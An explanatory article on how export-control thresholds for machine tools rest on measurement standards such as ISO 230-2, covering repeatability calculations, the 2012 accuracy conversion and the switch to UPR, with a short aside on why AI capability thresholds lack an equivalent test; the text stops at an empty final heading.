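# Measurement standards behind export-control thresholds, and what an equivalent test for AI capabilities would need

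## Control lists, thresholds and the tests behind them

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology leave the country. A control list names the items that need a licence, and many entries include a numerical threshold for a property such as pressure, frequency or computing rate. The threshold separates items that could serve a weapons programme from ordinary industrial goods of the same kind.

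Entry 2B001 of the *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) is typical. A milling machine needs a licence if its "unidirectional positioning repeatability" (UPR) is 0.9 micrometres (μm) or less along any linear axis with less than 1 m of travel. UPR describes how closely an axis returns to a position when approaching it from one direction, so a smaller figure means a better machine. The limit applies to machines that can move three linear axes and one rotary axis, or at least five axes, in coordination. Longer axes have looser limits, up to 6 μm for a five-axis machine with 4 m of travel or more.

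A limit of 0.9 μm is incomplete without a specified test. Suppose two engineers test the same machine. One starts it cold, sends the table to a single point three times and reports the distance between the two stops that are furthest apart. The other lets the machine warm up, sends the table to points all along the axis and calculates a statistical spread at the worst point. They will probably get different figures even though neither has made a mistake.

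An axis may repeat better in one direction than in the other, and the UK definition takes the smaller of the two values. A machine that scores 0.8 μm forwards and 1.2 μm backwards therefore counts as 0.8 μm and needs a licence. The same machine would fall outside the limit if the definition took the larger value. The definition of UPR settles these details by referring to clause 3.21 of ISO 230-2:2014. This is the 2014 edition of a machine-tool test code from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body whose members are national standards institutes.

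### Where the entries come from

Earlier lists were less exact. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes wartime proclamations that named contraband in phrases as broad as "arms, munitions, and naval supplies". Broad wording did little harm under a blockade, because a navy outside an enemy port could stop everything. In peacetime, most trade is legitimate, and licensing officials have to pick out the part that is not. Evans names three assumptions behind any export control system: that it is possible to define the items, which is the purpose of thresholds and tests, to know from whom to withhold them, and to control them in practice.

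Most governments take most of their control-list entries from regimes, which are groups of states that agree on a common list. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear items, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items. Wassenaar succeeded CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the communist states during the Cold War. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 participating states, including the United States and Russia, and they take all decisions by consensus.

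None of this binds an exporter directly. According to a description published by the World Trade Organization, Wassenaar decisions are politically binding, and each state applies them through its own legislation and at its own discretion. The European Union puts the agreed entries into Annex I of its dual-use regulation. The version in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/2199* (2019) states that it implements the controls of all four regimes and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United Kingdom kept Annex I as domestic law when it left the EU and has amended it since. The US Commerce Department maintains the Commerce Control List, which uses the same numbering, so machine tools are 2B001 there too.

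In the UK list, a code letter beside an entry shows its origin. Entry 2B001 has a W for Wassenaar. Another machine-tool entry, 2B201, has codes beginning with N for the NSG, and its limits are for a different quantity, positioning accuracy, measured under a different edition of the same ISO standard. One milling machine can therefore have two official figures for how well it positions itself, and neither converts neatly into the other. A few entries have no code. The one for quantum computers has none because the UK did not take that control from a regime.

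National control lists do not always copy the regime texts exactly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG's) *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) covers milling machines with a positioning accuracy better than 6 μm, while the UK entry that implements it covers machines at 6 μm or better. A machine at exactly 6 μm therefore falls under the UK control but not the NSG's 2023 text. Hardly any machines will have exactly that accuracy, but the example shows why apparently identical thresholds need checking. Countries also adopt new editions at different times. The export-control guide from Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, identifies the edition of each regime's list that it incorporates, such as June 2023 for the Australia Group and December 2023 for Wassenaar.

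### What a threshold needs around it

Metrology, the science of measurement, has names for the things a threshold depends on. Suppose a school nurse sends children home at a threshold of 38 °C. The measurand is the exact quantity the nurse intends to measure. "The child's temperature" is too vague, because it could mean the temperature in the mouth, ear or armpit, and an armpit usually gives a lower reading than a mouth. The test method is the written procedure for taking the measurement, including the type of thermometer, the time under the tongue and the wait after a hot drink.

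The decision rule determines what to do when measurement error leaves it unclear whether the threshold has been reached. If the thermometer shows 37.9 °C and is guaranteed accurate only to within 0.2 °C, the child may or may not have reached 38 °C. The nurse could go by the reading, send home every child who might have reached 38 °C, or send home only those who certainly have. Different children would go home under each rule, even though the threshold is the same.

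For the milling machine, the measurand is the unidirectional positioning repeatability (UPR) of one linear axis, and the test method comes from ISO 230-2:2014. The decision rule compares the result directly with the threshold, because a technical note in the list excludes measurement uncertainty. A result of 0.9 μm falls under the control and a result of 1.0 μm does not, regardless of the instrument's accuracy.

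### Four ways to fix a measurement

Drafters of control lists attach a test to a number in four main ways. The first, used in the milling entry, is to cite a particular edition of an outside standard. The entry for coordinate measuring machines, which check the dimensions of finished parts, does the same. The UK government's list covers machines whose maximum permissible error is (1.7 + L/1,000) μm or less, where L is the measured length in millimetres, "according to ISO 10360-2:2009". Over a length of 500 mm, the limit is 2.2 μm. Under the entry, the error that counts is the one for the most accurate configuration that the manufacturer specifies, with the best probe and the best environment. A short citation brings in a whole procedure that industry may already use, but the reader needs a second document to understand the law.

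Drafters can also write the test conditions into the list itself. Some controls on fibres for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, depend on "specific modulus", which is a material's stiffness divided by its weight per unit of volume. The list's definition requires measuring it at (23 ± 2) °C and (50 ± 5)% relative humidity. Heat and moisture can soften polymers, so a fibre just above the limit in a dry laboratory might fall below it in a humid one. This approach suits short tests, but for a long one the list would have to reproduce most of a standard, and the regime would have to keep that text up to date on its own.

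When a threshold uses a formula, nobody needs to test the item. Adjusted Peak Performance, the measure for computers, is calculated from processor specifications such as clock frequency and operations per cycle, and weighted by processor type. A computer rated above 70 weighted teraflops needs a licence, whether or not it ever reaches that speed in use. Two people working from the same data sheet should arrive at the same rating, which cannot be expected of two people measuring the same machine tool. The weakness of the formula is that the calculated figure may not closely match what the computer can do.

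The fourth device is to rely on the manufacturer's specification. The UK entry for certain ball bearings covers those with tolerances "specified by the manufacturer" at given classes of the standard ISO 492, so a licensing officer can use a catalogue to decide whether a bearing is covered. Entry 2B001 similarly covers machine tools that, according to the maker's technical specification, "can be equipped with" electronic devices for numerical control. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the entry by shipping the machine and its controller separately. Relying on the maker saves time and money, but the decisive statement then comes from a party with a commercial interest in the answer. The approach works best where customers would punish a false specification, as they presumably would with precision bearings.

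Real entries combine these devices. The one for high-strength optical fibre covers fibre that the manufacturer specifies as able to withstand a stated tensile stress in a "proof test". A note in the list defines that test as running a length of 0.5 to 3 m at 2 to 5 m per second between rollers about 150 mm across, at 20 °C and 40% humidity. For the positioning accuracy of machine tools, the NSG cites an ISO standard and adds its own conditions. These include keeping the machine and the measuring equipment at the same ambient temperature for 12 hours beforehand, and using equipment at least four times as accurate as the machine is expected to be.

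Some entries set a numerical threshold without specifying a test method. Under the UK entry for quantum computers, a machine with 34 to 99 working qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, needs a licence if its "C-NOT error" is at most 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand. The notes define this error as the average physical error of one basic two-qubit operation between nearest neighbours, but give no procedure for measuring it. Physicists can estimate such errors in more than one way, and the results may differ. A young technology may have no settled standard to cite, which leaves drafters to choose between an incomplete entry and no entry.

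### Dated and undated references

Standards bodies revise their standards, so a citation has to make clear which edition applies. A dated reference names one edition, and that edition still applies after the standard is revised. An undated reference, which gives no year or includes words such as "as amended", means the latest edition.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list cites some standards in a fixed edition and others as amended. Its accuracy limits for machine tools still refer to ISO 230/2 (1988), although ISO has published newer editions. Its definition of "contouring control", the coordinated movement of several axes along a curve, refers to ISO 2806 (1994) "as amended". The difference is sensible on the whole, because a new way of calculating accuracy could move thousands of machines across a 6 μm threshold, whereas a new edition of a vocabulary will usually change little. However,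 some entries count the axes that a machine can coordinate for contouring control, so a broader definition might add an axis to the count.

A dated reference preserves the limit the states agreed on, which was 6 μm as measured by the 1988 procedure. But manufacturers may have to keep running an old test for the licensing office after their customers have moved to a new one. An undated reference avoids this, but it allows a standards committee to change the real threshold without a decision by any government, which is hard to reconcile with a regime whose members decide by consensus.

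In practice, whether a list gives a standard's year, and which year it gives, can look accidental. The UK list cites ISO 10360-2:2009 in the entry for measuring machines but plain "ISO 10360-2" in its definition of measurement uncertainty. For "numerical control", the NSG cites ISO 2382 (2015), while the UK text omits the year. For "contouring control", the NSG cites the 1994 standard as amended, while the UK text cites a 1980 draft. These mismatches matter little because both lists write the definitions out in full, in nearly identical wording. A missing year in the citation for a test method would be far more serious, because the cited standard supplies the procedure.

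### From "capable of" to a number

Control lists also contain thresholds based on what an item could do. The UK list defines "missiles" as complete rocket and unmanned aircraft systems "capable of" delivering a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. The phrase is workable because payload and range are physical quantities that engineers can calculate from a design or check in flight, although someone still has to specify the trajectory and fuel load used to determine the range.

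A law that covers AI models "capable of" something, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a defended network, uses the same phrase as missile controls but has no equivalent of their payload and range figures. Its drafters would have to decide whether a model is capable if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, or only after specialists have spent a month building tools around it. Without a test method that settles such points, two competent laboratories could examine the same model and, without either making an error, reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies.

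## How ISO 230-2 turns a machine tool into a number

Machine tools are a good case for studying a test method closely because the industry has had an agreed one since 1988. They appear on control lists because they make parts for other machines, including weapons, and some of those parts work only if their dimensions are accurate to within a few micrometres. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its controls aim to avert the spread of nuclear weapons and prevent nuclear terrorism.

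In the best-known breach of machine-tool controls, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for ship propellers in the early 1980s, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk supplied the numerical controllers. The export paperwork described a simpler machine. When the sale became public in 1987, US officials argued that better propellers had made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. Critics replied that the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. The affair explains why governments care about such machines, but it has little to do with testing, because the deception was in the paperwork and not in a measurement.

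The ISO test examines one axis, or direction of movement, at a time. On many machines, a motor turns a "ball screw" that pushes the table along a guide. Suppose the controller sends the table to 300 mm and it stops at 300.0012 mm. The positioning deviation, the actual position minus the target position, is 1.2 μm. The machine's final figure comes entirely from such readings.

ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2014), the fourth edition of ISO 230-2, sets out how to take the readings. They must capture how the part that carries the cutting tool moves relative to the part that carries the workpiece, because this determines where the tool cuts. The machine must be fully assembled and working, but it holds no workpiece during the test. The result therefore measures how well an unloaded machine positions itself along one line. It does not reflect cutting forces, tool wear or the coordination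 of several axes, although the number of axes a machine can coordinate partly determines whether export controls apply to it.

### Temperature and air

Heat is the main problem. A 1 m screw grows by about 12 μm when it warms by 1 °C, according to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's technical guide, *PA と UPRの技術解説書* (2017). That is about thirteen times the 0.9 μm limit for a short axis.

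Clause 4.1 of the standard gives 20 °C as the ideal temperature for both the machine and the measuring instrument. At any other temperature, the tester must correct the readings to 20 °C using the expansion coefficients of the materials. The correction is imperfect because nobody knows those coefficients exactly, and ISO puts the uncertainty at typically 2 μm or more per metre for each degree away from 20 °C. The test report must therefore state the actual temperatures. The machine and instrument should stand in the test environment long enough to settle, preferably overnight, away from draughts, sunlight and overhead heaters.

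A steady temperature error harms repeatability less than these figures suggest. If the whole screw is 1 °C too warm throughout the test, every stop at a given target shifts by the same amount, so the spread of the stops stays the same. A temperature that changes during the test is worse because each stop shifts by a different amount. JMTBA therefore lets its members measure outside a constant-temperature room if they warm the machine up properly and the air temperature stays within ±1 °C over an hour of measurement. Much also depends on the machine's design. A machine that reads the table's position from a linear scale, in effect a very fine ruler fixed along the axis, is less sensitive to heat than one that infers it from the rotation of the screw.

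Warming up matters because friction heats the screw and bearings as the machine runs. The manufacturer specifies the warm-up or agrees it with the user. If no warm-up has been specified or agreed, a dummy run of the test is enough. According to ISO, an insufficient warm-up shows up as an ordered progression of deviations from one approach to the next. For example, five stops at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 μm from the target, in that order, suggest a machine that is still warming, while the same values in a jumbled order suggest ordinary scatter. The formula for repeatability gives the same result in both cases, so somebody has to check the order of the readings.

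The usual instrument is a laser interferometer, which measures distance in wavelengths of light, and the wavelength depends on the temperature, pressure and humidity of the air. According to the JMTBA guide, the instrument works best in completely still air or in air that a fan is stirring vigorously. It works worst when large pockets of warm and cool air drift slowly across the beam. An opening door, an air conditioner or a person walking past can disturb the reading, and so can floor vibration from a passing forklift.

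All these disturbances tend to add scatter and so make the machine look worse than it is. A manufacturer trying to impress a customer therefore has a reason to test carefully, but carelessness can help an exporter who would like to avoid a licence, because a worse figure may put the machine outside the control.

### Choosing positions and taking readings

For an axis of up to 2 m, clause 5.3.2 requires at least five target positions per metre and at least five in total. The machine must reach each target five times in each direction. An 800 mm axis therefore needs at least 50 readings, and a 2 m axis needs at least 100.

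The targets are spread along the axis at roughly equal distances, but the standard deliberately makes the spacing uneven. Where the tester is free to choose, target number i lies at

Pᵢ = (i − 1)p + r

where p is the nominal interval and r is a random number. The purpose of r is to catch errors that repeat. A ball screw may have a small flaw that returns with each turn, for example every 10 mm. Targets at exact multiples of 100 mm would meet the screw at the same point of its turn every time, and the test would miss the flaw altogether. The random number can be as large as one period of the expected error in either direction. If nobody knows the period, r stays within 30% of p, which for an interval of 150 mm means up to 45 mm either way.

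A machine's controller can store a table of known errors at certain points along an axis and adjust its commands to correct for them. In acceptance and reverification tests, ISO also requires targets that differ from those points. A machine may be very accurate at the corrected points and less accurate between them.

In the standard test cycle, the table moves along the axis, stopping at each target long enough for the instrument to record the position, and then returns through the same targets from the other direction. It does this five times. The standard also describes a "step cycle", in which the table approaches one target repeatedly before moving to the next, but does not allow it for acceptance tests without a special written agreement. One probable reason is that the step cycle leaves little time for slow drift to appear between approaches to a target.

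### From the readings to R and A

The calculation begins with each target position and each direction separately. Clause 3.13 defines the mean deviation, x̄, as the ordinary average of the five readings. Clause 3.18 defines s, the usual estimate of a standard deviation, which describes how far the readings typically lie from their mean:

s = √[ Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here x is a single deviation and n is the number of approaches, which is five. Clause 3.19 then defines the repeatability at that position and in that direction as

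R = 4s

The following figures are invented. They show one target position on a milling machine, in micrometres.

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.5, 2.1, 1.6, 2.0, 1.8 |
| Mean, x̄ | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Standard deviation, s | 0.158 | 0.255 |
| Repeatability, R = 4s | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| Band from x̄ − 2s to x̄ + 2s | 0.78 to 1.42 | 1.29 to 2.31 |

The forward readings differ from their mean by −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0 and 0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10. Dividing by 4 gives 0.025, and the square root of that is 0.158. Four times this is 0.63.

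The factor of 4 stands for a band that extends two standard deviations on either side of the mean. (The 1988 edition used three.) If the stops follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 95% of them fall within this band. The percentage holds only for a normal distribution, as *Laser Metrology and Machine Performance* points out, and ISO (1997) had by then dropped any assumption about the shape of the distribution from its definitions. The factor is therefore best read as a convention that everyone can apply in the same way, not as a guarantee of how often the machine will stop within the band.

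Five readings also give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if the stops follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true R, based on the forward readings above, is about 0.4 to 1.8 μm. A second test of the same machine could easily give a different result. JMTBA warns that results can also differ because repeatability depends on friction in the guides, seals, cables and covers, and this friction varies from day to day.

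The two means in the example differ by 0.7 μm. Clause 3.15 defines this difference as the reversal error, B. A common cause is slack between the screw and its nut. When the motor reverses, the screw turns slightly before the table begins to move.

Positioning accuracy, A, takes in the reversal error and the scatter together. Under clause 3.27, it is the distance from the lowest edge of any band to the highest edge of any band, over all positions and both directions:

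A = max(x̄ + 2s) − min(x̄ − 2s)

At the invented position, this is 2.31 − 0.78, or about 1.53 μm. The value for the whole axis is at least this large, and usually larger, because the means also vary between positions.

Correction by the controller can lower A without changing R. Suppose the builder programs the controller to remove the 0.7 μm reversal error exactly. The two means then coincide and A at this position falls from 1.53 to 1.02 μm, while both values of R stay the same. JMTBA gives this as the reason Wassenaar's machine-tool controls switched from accuracy to repeatability. Software can remove an error that repeats, but not random scatter, because it cannot predict it. A threshold for R therefore comes closer to testing the machine itself than a threshold for A, which partly tests how well somebody has set up the controller.

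### From positions to the axis

Each position on an axis has a forward and a backward R. Clause 3.21 defines the result for each direction as the largest R in that direction, which is the value at the worst position. The unidirectional positioning repeatability (UPR) in the control lists is the smaller of the two results.

The order of the two steps matters. Suppose that the milling machine in the invented example has an 800 mm axis with five target positions, of which the position above is number 1:

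| Position | Forward R (μm) | Backward R (μm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Largest value | 0.95 | 1.02 |

The UPR is 0.95 μm, which is above the 0.9 μm limit, so this axis does not trigger the licence requirement. Someone who misread the definition might take the smaller value at each position and then the largest of those. That gives 0.71 μm, and the machine appears to need a licence. Both calculations use the same readings, and both could fit the phrase "the smaller of the forward and backward values", so the reference to an exact clause is useful.

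Neither the UK list nor the Japanese guide explains why it uses the smaller value. The most likely reason is that an operator can choose the direction of approach. If a machine repeats well only when moving forwards, a careful programmer can make the table overshoot backwards and then come forwards to every position that matters. The better direction therefore shows what the machine can do for someone who needs the precision. The same reasoning appears in entry 2B001, which applies when "one or more" linear axes meet the limit, so a single good axis is enough however poor the others are.

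Using the worst position has the opposite effect and creates a loophole. Clause 5.3.2 sets a minimum number of target positions but no maximum, and the worst of twenty estimates tends to be higher than the worst of five. If a machine's readings were independent and normally distributed, with a true standard deviation of 0.17 μm at every position and in both directions, its UPR would typically be about 0.82 μm when tested at five positions. At twenty, it would typically be about 1.02 μm, on the other side of the limit, though both tests comply with the clause. This isn't evidence that exporters use the loophole, but a drafter could close it by fixing the number of positions.

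### The conditions that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adds

ISO 230-2 leaves much to agreement between the manufacturer and the user, including the speed of the table and the permitted change of temperature during the test. This is reasonable in a commercial standard, because the seller wants a favorable figure, the buyer wants an accurate one, and each has a reason to check the other. Export licensing lacks this safeguard, because the buyer and seller both want the sale to go through and neither gains from a strict test.

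The Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore settles many of the open points in its own text, through conditions that apply to positioning accuracy, A, under the 1988 edition. It does not explain these conditions, but the purpose of most is clear enough.

The machine and the instrument spend 12 hours at the same ambient temperature so that they don't expand by different amounts. During those hours, the slides must also move continuously, exactly as they will during the measurement. This brings the screws and bearings to their test temperature and keeps the readings from drifting. This warm-up requirement is stricter than the ISO text, under which the manufacturer can specify the warm-up.

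During the test, the machine must have all the mechanical, electronic and software compensation that the exporter will ship with it. Otherwise, an exporter could switch off the corrections for the test and switch them on again after delivery. In the example above, switching them off would raise A at the one position from 1.02 to 1.53 μm.

The reason for using an instrument four times as accurate as the machine is easiest to see with random errors, which combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. An instrument with a quarter of the machine's scatter inflates the measured scatter by only about 3%, while one with as much scatter as the machine inflates it by about 41%. JMTBA asks its members to follow the same rule for their export-control measurements.

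The supply voltage must also stay within 10% of its rated value and the frequency within 2 Hz, and the power must not fail during the test. A motor on an unsteady supply may accelerate or settle differently from one approach to the next, which would add scatter unrelated to the mechanics. Axes that are not under test must stay at the middle of their travel, because a heavy slide at the end of its guide can bend the structure slightly. The 2014 edition of the ISO standard requires only that the test report state where those axes were.

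The table must move at the rapid traverse rate, the speed the machine uses to travel between cuts. Speed affects both heating and overshoot, so fixing the rate prevents testers from choosing one that gives a convenient result. Machines that produce optical-quality surfaces are an exception and must move at 50 mm per minute or less.

Even this simple rule cannot always be followed literally. On a small machine, JMTBA explains, the table reaches the next target before it has room to reach full speed. The association therefore counts the rule as met if the tester sets the controller to rapid traverse with the speed override at 100%, whatever speed the table reaches. Someone had to notice the problem and publish this answer before every Japanese builder could run the test the same way.

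The technical notes to the UK's entry 2B001, which comes from Wassenaar, rely on the ISO procedure and add conditions on only a few points, such as how to treat long axes. They contain no equivalent rules on speed, warm-up or power supply.

### Long axes

For axes longer than 2 m, the ISO standard combines a quick check of the whole length with a full test over a 2 m stretch. In the quick check, the machine approaches targets about 250 mm apart, once in each direction. The manufacturer and user agree where in the normal working area the 2 m stretch should lie and, for axes over 4 m, how many such stretches to test.

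The UK government list replaces this agreement with a rule that every axis longer than 2 m is tested in 2 m segments, under the same clause as a short axis. An axis of more than 4 m and up to 8 m has two segments, and one of more than 8 m and up to 12 m has three. The leftover length is divided equally among the two ends and the gaps between segments. On a 10 m axis, three segments take up 6 m and the remaining 4 m makes four spaces of 1 m, so the segments run from 1 to 3 m, from 4 to 6 m and from 7 to 9 m. Because the rule fixes these positions, nobody can choose to test only the worn part of the axis.

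Each segment's UPR is the value at its worst position, and the exporter reports the smallest UPR of all the segments. If the three segments on the 10 m axis have values of 5.2, 7.5 and 8.1 μm, the axis has a UPR of 5.2 μm. Reporting the best segment suits a control on capability, because a user with a small part that needs high precision can clamp it over that stretch of the table.

### The current thresholds

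The table gives the repeatability limits in entry 2B001 of the UK government list in force on 16 December 2025. A machine meets the criterion if at least one linear axis has a UPR at or below the figure shown.

| Machine type | Travel under 1 m | Travel from 1 m to under 4 m | Travel of 4 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning, two or more coordinated axes | 0.9 μm | 1.1 μm | 1.1 μm |
| Milling, three linear axes plus one rotary | 0.9 μm | 1.1 μm | 1.1 μm |
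| Milling, five or more coordinated axes | 0.9 μm | 1.4 μm | 6.0 μm |
| Jig boring (drilling holes at exact positions) | 1.1 μm | 1.1 μm | 1.1 μm |
| Grinding, three or four coordinated axes | 1.1 μm | 1.1 μm | 1.1 μm |
| Grinding, five or more coordinated axes | 1.1 μm | 1.4 μm | 6.0 μm |

These figures can change from year to year. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced updated control lists after a meeting on 3 and 4 December 2025, and the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) reported that the new edition came out on 5 December. National lists follow with a delay. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) traces the EU's 2025 changes to the December 2024 Wassenaar edition.

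A higher figure in the table controls more machines, because it includes less precise ones. The figures are probably higher for long axes partly because precision is harder to achieve there. JMTBA expects UPR generally to rise with length, because the temperature is less even and the laser beam crosses more air, although it finds that length itself has little effect on machines with a linear scale.

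The limits change abruptly from one column to the next. A five-axis milling machine with a UPR of 3 μm on every axis falls outside them if its longest axis has a travel of 3.9 m, and inside them if the travel is 4.0 m. The shorter machine may still need a licence under the nuclear controls. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2023 text covers all milling machines with five or more coordinated axes, except those with more than 2 m of x-axis travel and an x-axis accuracy worse than 30 μm.

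Some machines in entry 2B001 have no repeatability limit. The entry covers electrical discharge machines, which erode metal with sparks, if they do not use a wire as the electrode and can coordinate two or more rotary axes. It also covers deep-hole drilling machines that can bore deeper than 5 m. An official can check either property from a drawing or a specification, without the apparatus needed to check a repeatability limit of 0.9 μm.

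## What happens to a threshold when the standard is revised

ISO published the first edition of ISO 230-2 in November 1988 and revised it in 1997, 2006 and 2014. Much of the procedure has stayed the same. The change that mattered most for export controls was to one number in the final calculation.

### From three standard deviations to two

In ISO's *Acceptance code for machine tools* (1988), the first edition, the accuracy of an axis is

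A = max(x̄ + 3s) − min(x̄ − 3s)

and the repeatability in one direction is 6s. The later formulas have 2s in place of 3s, and 4s in place of 6s. ISO made the change in 1997 to follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, a general reference work for all kinds of measurement, which recommended a factor of 2. The committee also hoped that the revised standard would win more uniform acceptance among ISO's member countries. Export licensing does not figure among its reasons. ISO lists four additions that the 2014 edition made to the 2006 one, and the factor is not among them, so the 2006 edition almost certainly used 2 as well.

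At the invented position in the previous section, A was 1.53 μm under the later formula, but the 1988 formula gives 1.94 μm for the same machine and readings.

The 1988 edition also let the tester calculate s by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest of the five readings by 2.326, instead of using the usual formula. For the forward stops in that example, the gap is 0.4 μm, so this shortcut raises s from 0.158 to 0.172 μm and the repeatability from 0.95 to 1.03 μm. Both results comply with the 1988 edition, but the 1997 edition keeps only the usual formula.

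### The conversion of 2012

The 2006 edition's formula gives lower figures than the 1988 edition's, so a limit left at 6 μm would have covered more machines. The Wassenaar states therefore lowered their limits when they agreed in December 2011 to adopt the newer edition. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) put the change into effect on 2 July 2012.

| Limit | 1988 edition | 2006 edition | Ratio |
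|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, turning and milling machines | 6 μm | 4.5 μm | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, grinding machines | 4 μm | 3 μm | 0.75 |
| Accuracy figure in an exception for some milling machines | 30 μm | 22.5 μm | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, less sensitive machine tools (2B991) | 20 μm | 15 μm | 0.75 |
| Periodic reconfirmation, turning and milling | 8 μm | 6.5 μm | 0.81 |
| Periodic reconfirmation, grinding | 6 μm | 5 μm | 0.83 |

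The last two rows cover machines that fall just outside the control, whose builders must reconfirm their accuracy every 18 months. The ratios in these rows differ from the others, probably because the drafters converted the main limit first and then added the same margin as before. That margin was 2 μm under both the old edition (8 − 6 and 6 − 4) and the new one (6.5 − 4.5 and 5 − 3). A consistent conversion would have reduced it to 1.5 μm.

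According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Wassenaar switched editions because ISO had cancelled the 1988 one. ISO cancelled that edition in December 1997, when it published the second, although the Bureau dates the cancellation of both earlier editions to 2006. Governments had therefore been testing machine tools against a cancelled edition for 14 years before the switch, and the controls still worked. Cancellation is a weaker reason to switch than it sounds, because anyone can still follow the old procedure.

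### Does 0.75 work?

The Bureau described 4.5 μm as the "correct positioning accuracy for the new standard", but no single figure can be correct for every machine, because the effect of the new formula depends on the kind of error a machine makes.

Let E be the difference between the highest and lowest mean deviations on the axis, over all positions and both directions. This is the part of the error that repeats. Suppose also that the scatter, s, is the same at every position and in both directions, and that both calculations use the same readings. Then

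A (1988) = E + 6s

A (later editions) = E + 4s

The figure under the new edition is 0.75 times the figure under the old one only if E = 2s. The ratio is two thirds for a machine whose errors are all scatter (E = 0) and close to 1 for a machine with almost no scatter. An accuracy of 6 μm under the old edition could therefore become anything from 4 to nearly 6 μm under the new one.

Three invented machines show the effect, with all figures in micrometres.

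| Machine | E | s | A (1988) | Licence at 6? | A (later) | Licence at 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.4 | 0.7 | 5.6 | Yes | 4.2 | Yes |
| Steady | 4.5 | 0.2 | 5.7 | Yes | 5.3 | No |
| Erratic | 0.5 | 0.95 | 6.2 | No | 4.3 | Yes |

The steady machine misses its targets by a lot, but by nearly the same amount each time. After the conversion, export controls no longer covered it but did cover the erratic machine, although neither machine had changed.

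The two formulas are approximations because they assume the same scatter at every position, which real machines do not have. But a worked example in the 1988 edition also departs from 0.75, and it does not depend on that assumption. The axis in the example has an accuracy, A, of 18.03 μm and a repeatability below 12 μm in each direction. Since that edition defines repeatability as 6s, s must be below 2 μm at every position. Changing 3s to 2s takes one s off each end of the range, so A falls by less than 4 μm, to no less than about 14.0 μm. Multiplying the original A by 0.75 would give 13.5 μm, which is too low.

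The number of real machines that changed status in 2012 would depend on how many had both errors far from E = 2s and an accuracy close to the limit. The conversion made no difference to most machines, because their accuracy is nowhere near the limit. Oddly, the machines it released from control were steady ones with poor accuracy on paper. A buyer can correct errors that repeat, so such a machine may be more useful for precise work than an erratic one with a better figure.

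### Why accuracy gave way to repeatability

Wassenaar dealt with this problem at its December 2014 plenary, when it replaced accuracy with UPR in the controls on turning, milling, jig boring and grinding machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) brought the change into US law in May 2015. The Bureau said the main reason was that UPR represents the best accuracy a machine can achieve. It added that the change might close a "loophole", because measured accuracy depends on the controller's compensation.

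The Bureau did not explain how the loophole would work, but the steady machine illustrates one possible way. It leaves the factory with an accuracy of 5.3 μm under the 2006 edition, so it is not accurate enough to be controlled under the 4.5 μm limit. After export, the buyer measures the errors with a laser interferometer and enters corrections that reduce E from 4.5 to 0.5 μm. This improves the accuracy to 1.3 μm, which would have made the machine subject to control if the corrections had been entered before export.

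ISO's text did little to prevent this. Under the 1988 edition, testers "may" use the machine's built-in compensation, and under the 1997 edition they only have to report using it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group requires a test with the compensation that the exporter will ship, but that condition cannot cover corrections the buyer works out after delivery.

The UPR calculation does not include E. If s is the same everywhere, UPR is 4s, which is 0.8 μm for the steady machine and 3.8 μm for the erratic one. Under today's limit of 0.9 μm for short-axis milling machines, the steady machine needs a licence again and the erratic one does not. Each machine has changed status twice since 2011, though neither has been altered.

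For this second change, the states had to decide afresh which machines mattered, and they did not try to convert the old limits. For milling and turning machines with five or more axes, the first UPR thresholds were 1.1 μm for travel under 1 m, 1.4 μm from 1 m to under 4 m, and 6 μm for 4 m or more. No single ratio could have produced all three from one accuracy limit. Setting new limits was probably more honest than applying a factor and calling the result equivalent.

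Used machines posed a problem because many came with a figure for accuracy but none for UPR. During the Wassenaar discussions, delegations considered a rule of thumb, which the Bureau attributes to ISO, of "a factor of 1 to 3" between accuracy and UPR. This may mean either that accuracy is typically three times UPR or that the ratio is between 1 and 3.

With constant scatter, the ratio of A to UPR is

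(E + 4s) / 4s = 1 + E/4s

A ratio of 3 therefore requires E = 8s. But the 2012 conversion is exact only at E = 2s, where the ratio is 1.5. If the rule of thumb means three to one, the two conversions assume quite different typical machines. For the steady machine, the ratio is about 6.6, which fits neither reading. An official who divided its accuracy of 5.3 μm by 3 would estimate a UPR of about 1.8 μm and allow its export without a licence, although the true value is 0.8 μm. The Bureau of Industry and Security said only that the ratio could assist with classification, and nobody should rely on it for more than that. It is sensible to test a used machine that is close to a limit.

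### Several editions in force at once

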